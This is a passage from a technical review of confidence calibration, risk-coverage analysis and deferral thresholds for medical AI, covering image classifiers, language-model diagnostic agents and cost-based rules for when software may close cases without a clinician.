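| Unfamiliarity detector | Distance from the training data | Small for Mahalanobis, larger for nearest neighbours | Gaps in training |

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers compare the confidence scores with the actual share of right answers. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, calculate it by sorting cases into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

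ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*n*) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

where *n*_b is the number of cases in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

A low ECE can conceal serious overconfidence in the autonomous stream. Take 1,000 cases, 600 with a confidence of 0.99 and 400 with a confidence of 0.80. If 97% of the 600 and 80% of the 400 are right, then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.012.

If the software alone closes the 600 cases to which it assigns a confidence of 0.99, it makes 18 mistakes, three times the 6 that this confidence implies. The average calibration error still looks excellent, partly because it includes the 400 well-calibrated cases, which go to a clinician anyway.

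Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.02, which still looks small. A better check is to count the errors among cases above the threshold and compare that count with the number expected from the scores.

Some researchers accept much larger values. Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, call a model well calibrated if its ECE is below 0.10. That standard is too loose for a system that closes cases alone when the tolerable error rate is around 1%. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, found that only 19 of 78 studies measured calibration. Their median ECE was 0.08 on the developers' own test data and roughly double that under changed conditions.

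### Rescaling the score

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, *T*, before the softmax. At *T* = 2, logits of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Developers choose the *T* that makes the true diagnoses most probable across a set of cases kept out of training.

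A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The two networks in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) were underconfident and needed temperatures of 0.66 and 0.59. They may have been underconfident because they were trained with label smoothing, which discourages probabilities close to 0 or 1. Rescaling lowered the better network's ECE from 0.053 to 0.025 without changing its accuracy.

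With two classes, temperature scaling does not change the ranking of cases by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the logits and scaling divides every gap by the same number. With *T* = 2, a threshold of 0.81 after scaling selects the same cases as a threshold of 0.95 before scaling. If a hospital keeps the threshold at 0.95, the required gap doubles from 2.9 to 5.9 and the software closes fewer cases.

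With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. A case with logits of 4, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.965, and one with logits of 3, 0 and −10 has 0.953. At a temperature of *T* = 2, these become 0.787 and 0.817, so the second case ranks higher.

A single temperature cannot correct every error. In a two-class model, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. Suppose developers train a network on data in which half the patients have disease, then use it where only 10% do. A patient with an output of 0.5 then has a risk of about 10%. Platt scaling can correct this because it multiplies the logit by one number and adds another.

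Isotonic regression is more flexible. It looks for the step-shaped curve that best fits the observed accuracy, on the condition that the curve never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose developers have 100 test cases at each of four confidence levels:

| Raw confidence | Share right | Confidence after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 78% | 0.80 |
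| 0.90 | 93% | 0.93 |

Accuracy falls between the second and third levels, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both their joint accuracy of 80%. This can correct a score that is too low in one range and too high in another. But the merged cases now have equal scores, so no threshold can separate them. Small samples are also a problem. If all 50 cases in the top group are right, the method gives them a confidence of 1.00, although 50 cases cannot rule out an error rate of several per cent.

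Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset, none of them medical. Temperature scaling produced a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 16 of them. For a 110-layer network sorting photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which cases to defer. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every case a confidence of 0.90, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ability to do so is called discrimination, a word many medical papers use for the different ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

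To measure how well a confidence score ranks answers, researchers sort the cases by confidence and calculate the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Plotting these error rates gives a risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve (AURC) is smaller when mistakes are concentrated among the least confident cases.

Albzour and Lam show that calibration can get worse while ranking improves. They tested two networks on 917 images of single cells from cervical smears, then averaged the networks' probabilities. The average was less well calibrated than the better single network, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.025, but its AURC was about half as large, at 0.0022 against 0.0045. It made no mistakes among its most confident 72.8% of cases, whereas the single network made its first mistake after 18.3%.

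The lower AURC is firmer evidence than the gap between 72.8% and 18.3%, because it appeared in all five rounds of testing, whereas a single confident mistake ends an error-free run. But AURC counts a missed abnormality the same as a false alarm, and the combined model missed 14 of the 675 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. A clinic that wanted to clear normal smears automatically might still prefer the single network.

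Whether a system needs good calibration, good ranking or both depends on how it uses the score:

- To put a worklist in order, it needs only good ranking.
- To close the most confident 30% of cases, it also needs only good ranking, provided someone measures the error rate in that group directly.
- To close every case with a stated risk below 0.5%, it needs calibration near that value, and good ranking if it is to close many cases.
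- To weigh the harm of a missed disease against that of an unnecessary test, or to compare the software's chance of error with a clinician's, it needs calibrated probabilities.
- To show a clinician a figure such as "95% confident", it needs calibration, because the clinician will probably take the number literally.

Conformal prediction attaches an error guarantee to a model's output. It does not require calibrated probabilities, although poor ranking makes its results less useful.

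### Comparisons on medical images

Expensive scores do not reliably beat softmax. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. They tested three model configurations on three diseases: diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. No method was best throughout. These are results for one of the models, a general-purpose image network:

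| Disease | AURC with softmax | AURC with altered copies | AURC with ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.190 |

For macular degeneration, using altered copies reduced the same network's AURC from 0.126 to 0.052. At an error rate of at most 5%, the network could keep 57.3% of images instead of 4.7%. The same method made diabetic retinopathy screening slightly worse, so a hospital could not rely on the macular degeneration result to choose a method for both diseases.

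The ensemble's spread ranked errors worse than softmax did for all nine combinations of disease and model. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems, because Jebeli and colleagues trained five final layers on one fixed network. All five relied on the same features and were less able to disagree. Spread also doesn't measure ambiguity. If all five layers give an image a probability of 0.5, the spread is zero and the image counts as certain. Albzour and Lam's combined model, which did improve the ranking, used two separately trained networks and scored cases by the networks' average probability.

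One of the three configurations used a training method designed to improve calibration, which had worked on everyday photographs. On the retinal images, however, this configuration had the highest ECE of the three for every disease, reaching 0.35 for macular degeneration.

In Maganti's vessel-tracing study, uncertainty scores from altered copies of an image distinguished wrong pixels from correct ones better than scores from five networks or dropout. In randomly chosen pairs of one wrongly and one correctly classified pixel, the wrong pixel had the higher uncertainty 88% of the time with altered copies, 83% with five networks and 72% with dropout. Temperature scaling did not change the figures for altered copies or dropout. The main test used only 20 images, and the errors clustered at vessel edges and thin tips, where flipping or rotating an image is especially likely to change the result,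 so this advantage may not extend to diagnosing a whole image.

For diabetic retinopathy, none of the scores that Jebeli and colleagues tested could support much automation. Even with the best combination of model and score, the software could handle only 6% of images alone while keeping its error rate within 5%. Part of the problem was that the models, when given one patient with disease that needed referral and one without, assigned the higher risk to the right patient only about 80% of the time.

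## Confidence in diagnostic systems built on language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses and calculates a probability for each. A language model writes its diagnosis as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token but not for the diagnosis as a whole. Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev* that developers must work out the probability of a decision afterwards from the token probabilities, and there are several ways to do this.

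In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but the other four were almost inevitable once it had written that one. They raised the average token probability to 0.754, which looks fairly confident for a wrong diagnosis.

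Suppose a diagnosis has a five-token name, and the first token has a probability of 0.2 while the other four have 0.98 each. The ordinary average is 0.82, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the product is 0.18. The product is the probability of that exact string, but it shrinks as names get longer. It also doesn't account for synonyms. A model might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so that each looks doubtful even though they mean the same thing.

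Tang and Chen avoid the problem with a model that receives a list of candidate answers with each case and, like a classifier, outputs a probability for each answer instead of generating text. They compared it with a text-writing version trained from the same base model on the same images. Calibration error was up to ten times lower, and accuracy was similar except in counting blood cells, where the text-writing version did better. The new model also received more training signal per image, so the output format may not explain the whole improvement. The method suits a question such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung, but it suits an open-ended consultation less well because the probabilities add up to 1 even if the patient's disease is missing from the list.

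### Five substitutes for a single score

Developers of systems that do write their diagnoses have five main kinds of score to choose from:

- **Token probability** summarises the probabilities of the words in the answer, often by their geometric mean.
- **Stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt requests one, such as "85 out of 100". It works with commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities.
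- **Hedging** is the share of words such as "may", "suggest" and "possible" in the text. One version of the score is 1 − *h*/(*k* + 1), where *h* is the number of hedging words and *k* the number of all words.
- **Agreement across runs** measures how similar the answers are when the model works through the same case several times.
- **Trained probes** are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is right. They require access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers.

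A language model's stated confidence is easy to obtain and easy for a clinician to read, but it may not measure correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions on general subjects and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model received its own answer and either released it to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

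Kumaran used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each confidence score predicted outcomes. For correctness, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Depending on the model and the questions, the AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical confidence ratings and from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability.

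The result might only mean that the models give an answer whenever their confidence passes some internal threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probability. The remainder still predicted which answers a model would give, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore partly select answers the model was going to give anyway.

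How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also varies between medical specialties. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. Expected calibration error averaged 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A single confidence threshold for all specialties would therefore let through more errors in some than in others. The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly with an error of 0.060.

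Ren and colleagues found stronger evidence for stated confidence. They compared 27 confidence scores on 583 consultations and case reports, giving Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of the information about each patient. On two of the three datasets, stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than token probability or agreement did. On the third, which came from licensing exams, agreement did best. GPT-4.1's stated confidence also rose almost in step with its accuracy as it received more information. This is useful, but a score can rise with average accuracy without identifying the patients whose diagnoses are wrong.

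### Agreement across runs in a simulated emergency department

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested several of these scores on an agent that carries out a whole diagnostic encounter. The agent runs on a hospital's own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Each encounter goes as follows:

1. A second language model plays the patient. It receives the complaint and history from a real patient's record, along with any regular medicines, and opens with the complaint.
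2. The agent questions the patient and can request physical findings, blood and urine tests, scan reports and microbiology results, which the software takes from the record.
3. Within ten turns, the agent submits one diagnosis and an account of its reasoning.

The main test used 551 cases from one American hospital. Each patient had one of seven conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a clot in the lung or a urinary infection. Another language model compared the agent's diagnoses with the hospital's. Doctors reviewed 181 of the cases and agreed with that model in 92.3% of them.

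The agent worked through every case five times. Zhang and colleagues set it to pick the most probable token almost every time, but the runs could still diverge, because a small difference early in an encounter can lead to different questions and tests. To measure agreement, a separate program turns each diagnosis into a list of numbers *e*, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of runs:

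*S* = 2/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

Five runs (*N* = 5) form ten pairs. Suppose four runs end in "appendicitis" and one in "diverticulitis", and the similarity of the two words is 0.5. Six pairs match and four do not, so the score is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.8. At a threshold of 0.90, the system would hand the case to a clinician because of one different run. Differences in wording can also lower the score when all five runs mean the same disease.

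Agreement on the diagnosis separated right from wrong cases better than any other score:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the diagnosis | 0.860 |
| Absence of hedging in the reasoning | 0.792 |
| Agreement of the reasoning | 0.785 |
| Token probability of the diagnosis | 0.747 |
| Density of medical terms in the reasoning | 0.426 |

The difference between agreement and token probability was too large to be explained by chance, and agreement was also the best score for the diagnosis in three other language models. Reasoning full of medical terms was, if anything, slightly more common in cases the model got wrong.

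Zhang and colleagues then simulated a rule under which the agent handles a case alone if its agreement score is at least 0.90:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles the case alone | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Agent passes the case to a clinician | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| Total | 499 | 52 | 551 |

The agent was wrong in 1.1% of the cases it handled autonomously and 17.6% of those sent for review. Using a token-probability threshold of 0.98 instead produced about the same number of errors in the autonomous cases, but allowed the agent to handle only 22.5% of all cases autonomously, less than half as many.

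Three errors are too few to fix the error rate precisely. The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the error rate *p* at which three or fewer errors in 272 cases would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(272, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)²⁷²⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over *i* = 0 to 3

The upper limit on the error rate is about 3.2%, nearly three times the observed rate. If the system handled 10,000 similar cases alone, a hospital could expect about 110 errors at the observed rate, but the data are compatible with more than 300. The upper limit is valid only if nobody chose the threshold because it did well on these same cases.

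More runs per case made the rule stricter. Going from three runs to ten cut the number of errors that got through from seven to one, but also lowered coverage from 51.7% to 46.3%. Five runs used about five times as much computation as one. A hospital can do the runs in parallel to reduce the wait, but it still has to pay for all of them.

The threshold of 0.90 is also specific to this set-up. When Zhang and colleagues changed the program that compares the diagnoses, coverage at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. A hospital that replaced this small component would have to set the threshold again.

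Unlike ChestLink, this agent acts alone by naming a disease. All 551 patients had one of seven conditions, so the test doesn't show how often the agent's answers would agree with one another for a patient who had some other condition or nothing seriously wrong.

### Where agreement weakens

Zhang and colleagues tested how the scores behave when information is poor by removing the history from the model that played the patient. That model then made up symptoms, although the agent could still obtain genuine test results. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but it still separated correct from incorrect diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.875. A fixed threshold on agreement would therefore have sent more cases to clinicians.

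Token probability and hedging changed much less. In pneumonia cases, both scores moved towards greater certainty and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy fell. A hospital relying on either score would have had no warning that the agent was working from invented histories.

Agreement was also less useful on harder cases. VivaBench consists of 990 cases, many of them unusual, from published reports in ten groups of specialties. Its lenient scoring accepts certain alternative diagnoses as correct, but the AUC for agreement was still only 0.719. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, the autonomous stream contained 32.0% of cases and was 89.9% accurate, which means about 32 errors in 317 cases.

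Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy for older patients than for younger adults on both sets of hospital cases. An exploratory analysis at a fixed threshold suggested the same pattern. The cause could be bias in the model, more complicated illness or differences in the records, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. A hospital would need to check the error rate by age among cases the system handles alone, because a low overall rate could hide a higher one among the patients at greatest risk.

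Some errors persisted across repeated runs. In one VivaBench case, a patient had high blood calcium because of an overactive parathyroid gland, but the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that can also raise calcium. In another, the patient had secretly taken a drug that caused attacks of weakness, and the agent diagnosed a thyroid disorder that causes similar attacks. Extra runs help little in such cases because each is likely to produce the same plausible but wrong diagnosis.

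Other stable "errors" had more to do with the reference diagnosis than with the agent. One hospital record listed diverticulitis, but the agent repeatedly diagnosed an inflamed fatty pouch on the bowel, which matched the radiology report. The coding system had no code for that condition, so the hospital had used a substitute. The autonomous stream may therefore contain fewer mistakes than were counted.

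Ren and colleagues explain why a model can give the same answer on repeated runs even when the patient's symptoms don't point to a single diagnosis. If a patient reports only a fever, then flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the answers should vary between runs. But flu is so common in the training data that the model may answer "flu" every time.

Varying the instructions is one way to make the runs less alike. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, did this for children's epilepsy medicines in Uganda. Their system wrote and revised its own instructions as it compared its suggestions with local doctors' prescriptions for 50 patients. It then combined recommendations from five versions of those instructions, giving more weight to versions that had done well on other patients. The most confident half of its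 recommendations matched the doctor's prescription 95% of the time, and the most confident quarter 99%. A match shows that the system learned local practice, but doesn't show that the child received the best treatment.

### Models that read images

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested nine confidence scores for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They judged each score by how many of a model's answers it would allow a hospital to accept without review. They asked five openly available models questions about medical images. For each score, they then looked for a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit on new questions of the same kind. They call the share of answers above that threshold certified coverage.

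These are five of the nine scores on questions about X-rays, CT and MRI, for all five models together and an error limit of 20%:

| Score | AUC | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.659 | 11.5% |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.646 | 9.9% |
| Stated confidence | 0.632 | 0% |
| InternalInspector, a trained probe | 0.681 | 7.6% |
| BICR, a trained probe | 0.695 | 6.0% |

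BICR ranked answers best overall, as measured by AUC, but certified only about half as many answers as token probability did. This can happen because AUC counts all pairs of answers equally, whereas certified coverage depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers. No answers about pathology images were certified with any of the scores.

An error limit of 20% is far too loose for most diagnoses. At 10%, no score qualified for the five models together in the main tests, and at 5% none qualified at all. This is partly because the models answered only 31% to 72% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set. The three most accurate models did much better when assessed separately on the radiology questions, with about half of their answers certified at the 20% limit. One of them had 26.9% of its answers certified at the 10% limit after its probe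 received local training.

Local training helped because the probes had originally been trained on everyday photographs. With 500 labelled radiology questions for retraining BICR and another 500 for setting the threshold, certified coverage for the five models together rose from 6.8% to 37.6%.

A probe can also predict correctness without detecting whether the model used the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the wording of the questions. With an AUC of 0.786, it separated right from wrong answers about radiology images better than the original BICR did. They also replaced medical images with unrelated photographs. If a model's answer stayed the same, it had probably not depended on the image, yet none of the trained probes gave those answers lower confidence. A high confidence score may therefore mean only that the model usually gets that type of question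 right.

Stated confidence also did poorly in a test on brain scans. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed eight models 3,888 MRI slices from healthy volunteers and from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. For each slice, the models said whether it showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold for any model kept errors to 5% of the accepted answers, even though the researchers chose the thresholds using the correct answers. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of slices without deferring, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

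The models' confidence depended mainly on which answer they gave. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no" answers, it was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* found a similar pattern for GPT-4o on children's wrist X-rays. GPT-4o gave high confidence for most "fracture" answers and low confidence for most others. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another older model in that study, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of images.

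Sabbaghziarani and colleagues show how this pattern can make the same score look good in one group of people and bad in another. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Cov(*c*, *z*) = *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)(PPV − NPV) + *W*

Here *q* is the share of "yes" answers, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average confidence of "yes" and "no" answers. PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. *W* is the part that comes from differences in confidence between right and wrong answers of the same kind, and a useful threshold depends on those differences.

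Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so PPV − NPV is −1 and *W* is zero. Gemma-4-12B is more confident when it answers "yes", so in this group it is more confident when it is wrong. Among the patients, "yes" answers were right more often than "no" answers, so the same tendency made the model more confident when it was right. The relationship between confidence and correctness reversed between the two groups for all eight models.

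A hospital that tested only on healthy people could wrongly conclude that a model was safe to act alone. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 95.7% of the volunteers' slices and would have met the 5% limit on them without deferring any. But it missed 58% of the slices with marked tumour or treatment-related change. These marks came from several types of scan, so some changes may not have been visible on the slice the model received. When the researchers restricted the test to large lesions and to negative slices well away from any marked area, the four models they rechecked still could not meet the 5% limit.

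### Asking for more information

Besides deciding or deferring, a conversational system can ask for more information. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. A model might diagnose appendicitis immediately. Asking first about other symptoms and whether anyone else is ill would reveal that the patient has watery diarrhoea and that two relatives fell ill after the same lunch, which makes gastroenteritis far more likely.

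To use this option well, a system needs a confidence score that drops when important facts are missing. Ren and colleagues built one called MedConf, which looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and compares them with the patient's report, marking each as present, missing or contradicted. In one example, it gives appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms are missing. The missing symptoms also suggest what to ask next. With Llama-3.1 on synthetic patients, MedConf's AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other scores.

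Allowing a model to ask for more evidence may not help. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) created 200 situations by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients. A model could diagnose the patient, defer to a clinician, or ask for one more fact and then diagnose or defer. Qwen, Gemini and GPT models received the same evidence but did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence, so a real system would also need a rule for questions that nobody can answer.

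Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same situations without the option to ask. Their percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the option to ask, Qwen made 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, so the share of its diagnoses that were right fell from 77% to 72%. It corrected or withdrew 14 of its original 32 wrong diagnoses but made new errors in other cases. The option was more useful when Qwen had all the evidence, where wrong diagnoses fell by 14 percentage points.

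Letting Qwen choose which fact to ask for did not clearly help either. It made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after receiving a fact it had chosen and 57.1% of the time after a randomly chosen one, but 64.8% of its diagnoses were right in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Choosing the fact may have led Qwen to diagnose more often but not more reliably, although the difference in frequency was close to what chance could produce.

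In an emergency, software may have to listen while a clinician asks the questions. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small language model to follow such a conversation and, after each stretch of dialogue, either wait or offer a diagnosis. For each training conversation, they found the earliest point from which another model kept giving the right diagnosis. They taught their model to wait before that point and answer after it, then trained it further, rewarding early, correct and stable diagnoses.

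Ge and colleagues designed a diagnostic system to make suggestions to a clinician who stays in charge of the conversation. Its first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of 60 simulated emergencies and 51.2% of 69 history-taking conversations. From then on, 16.4% of its outputs in the emergencies and 48.3% in the history-taking conversations failed to give the right diagnosis. Both failure rates were the lowest in a comparison that included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 with their reasoning modes switched off.

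## Setting the threshold and guaranteeing an error rate

Somebody has to choose the confidence score above which the software may close a case alone. The best threshold depends on how the harm from a mistake compares with the value of a clinician's time. A hospital may also want a guarantee that the error rate above the threshold will stay below a stated limit, and providing that guarantee takes a lot of data when errors are rare.

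### Chow's rule

The usual starting point is a rule that Chow published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine may either classify an item or reject it, which means passing it on undecided. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs *c*. If the machine has confidence *q* in its leading answer, answering costs 1 − *q* on average. It should therefore answer when 1 − *q* is less than *c*, or

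*q* > 1 − *c*.

If a rejection is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the machine should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.8. With only two classes, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the machine would never reject anything if a rejection were at least half as bad as a wrong answer.

The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the cut-off, which is why calibration matters here. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at *c* = 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and describes an alternative that looks for the cut-offs with the lowest total cost without using them.

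Chow's rule fits medicine poorly because it assigns the same penalty to every error and a single fixed penalty to every rejected case, although the clinician who receives the case may get it wrong too.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a reading

Both problems are easy to fix for software that may only clear cases as normal. Let *p* be the patient's probability of disease, *C* the cost of missing it, *r* the cost of a clinician's reading and *s* the clinician's sensitivity. The average costs are:

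- software clears the case: *p* × *C*
- clinician reads the case: *r* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C*

The second line includes the disease that the clinician misses. Clearing the case is cheaper when

*p* < *r*/(*s* × *C*).

If one missed case is weighted the same as 1,000 clinician readings and the clinician detects 90% of disease, the threshold is 1/(0.9 × 1,000), or about 0.11%, so the software may clear patients whose risk is below 1 in 900. If the clinician detects only 60%, the threshold rises to 0.17%, because each reading prevents fewer misses.

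The formula can also be used in reverse to find the trade-off that a threshold implies. A hospital that lets software clear patients with a risk of up to 1% is in effect treating a missed disease as no worse than 111 readings.

Unnecessary recalls raise the threshold. Suppose the clinician recalls a share *f* of healthy patients for further tests, and each such recall costs *F*. Reading a case then costs an extra (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*, and the software should clear the case when

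*p* < (*r* + *fF*)/(*sC* + *fF*).

If the clinician recalls 5% of healthy patients and a needless recall costs as much as 20 readings, the threshold doubles to 0.22%. Some healthy people are better off if no clinician reads their scan, because this spares them a needless recall.

No dataset can supply *C*, because *C* weighs harm to a patient against staff time. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) propose that local clinicians set the penalties and the acceptable error rates. Five clinicians helped set both for the study, and the agreed penalties for a patient with melanoma were 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for an urgent specialist appointment. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic describe threshold settings that a hospital's governance committee can choose, document and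 revise. Patients should also have a say, since a missed diagnosis harms them while the hospital saves the time a reading would take. A vendor is badly placed to choose alone, because the burden of a reading depends on how short of staff each hospital is.

Small changes in the penalties assigned to errors can greatly affect a system's decisions. Li and Yu built decision rules for chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 and other lung disease. With the original penalties, the rules recommended no action for 0.54% of the sick patients. Halving the penalty for that mistake raised the figure to 3.05%, while doubling it left the figure almost unchanged at 0.55%. Li and Yu also added an option to refer patients, and when they set the penalty for referral very low, the rules referred everyone.

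### Error against coverage

A hospital that cannot agree on costs can start from the risk–coverage curve for its own past cases, which shows how the error rate changes with coverage. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives several points on such a curve, with accuracy in place of the error rate, for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital admissions to 12 care pathways:

| Threshold | Coverage | Share of accepted cases that were right |
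|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

This model could safely take over very little work. The last row covers only about 90 admissions, so its accuracy figure depends on one or two errors.

Raising the threshold can lower accuracy on the cases the system still decides alone. Moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 hands over the cases that score between those values, and if the system was more accurate on them than on the cases above 0.8, its average accuracy falls. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the system is no more accurate in any band of scores than on all the cases above it combined. A hospital can check this by sorting test cases into bands by score. In the admissions data, accuracy rose through all five bands, from 23.1% to 93.9%.

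The condition failed in a test on film ratings, where Doku used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. Dropping the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the average error, but dropping 15% or more made it higher than dropping none. The score measured how much data the model had, but most of the remaining errors came from changes over time.

A low average error rate among the cleared cases can also hide a higher rate among the last cases added when the threshold was raised. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated clearing mammograms unread if software gave them a low score on a scale of 1 to 10. Clearing scores of 1 and 2 would have saved 17% of readings and missed 1% of the mammograms with cancer. Clearing all scores up to 5 would have saved 47% and missed 7%.

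Assume that 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer. At the higher threshold, the cleared group then has about 0.9 cancers per 1,000 women, which is below the break-even risk of 1.1 per 1,000 in the cost example above. But mammograms scored 3 to 5 make up 30% of the examinations and contain 6% of the cancers, or about 1.2 per 1,000, so clearing them gains nothing on those costs. The cleared group's average is below break-even only because the risk among scores 1 and 2 is very low. The published percentages are rounded and half of the mammograms came from ordinary clinics, so these figures only illustrate the method. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the best threshold probably depends on local practice and needs.

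### Two cut-offs with a review zone

Software that may act on both normal and abnormal results needs two cut-offs. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives them by extending Chow's rule to cases where some errors are worse than others. Prat and colleagues' software for bladder images labels an image malignant above the upper cut-off and benign below the lower one, and a person reviews everything in between.

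*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) tested a review zone (a "safety zone" in the paper) on retinal scans. The patients had a form of macular degeneration in which abnormal blood vessels leak fluid into the retina. At each visit, a specialist decides whether to inject a drug into the eye or wait. The software, deepeye TPS, scores disease activity from 0 to 100. Rothaus and colleagues estimated the probability of an injection at each score, then deferred all scans scoring 33 to 64, where that probability was between 20% and 80%.

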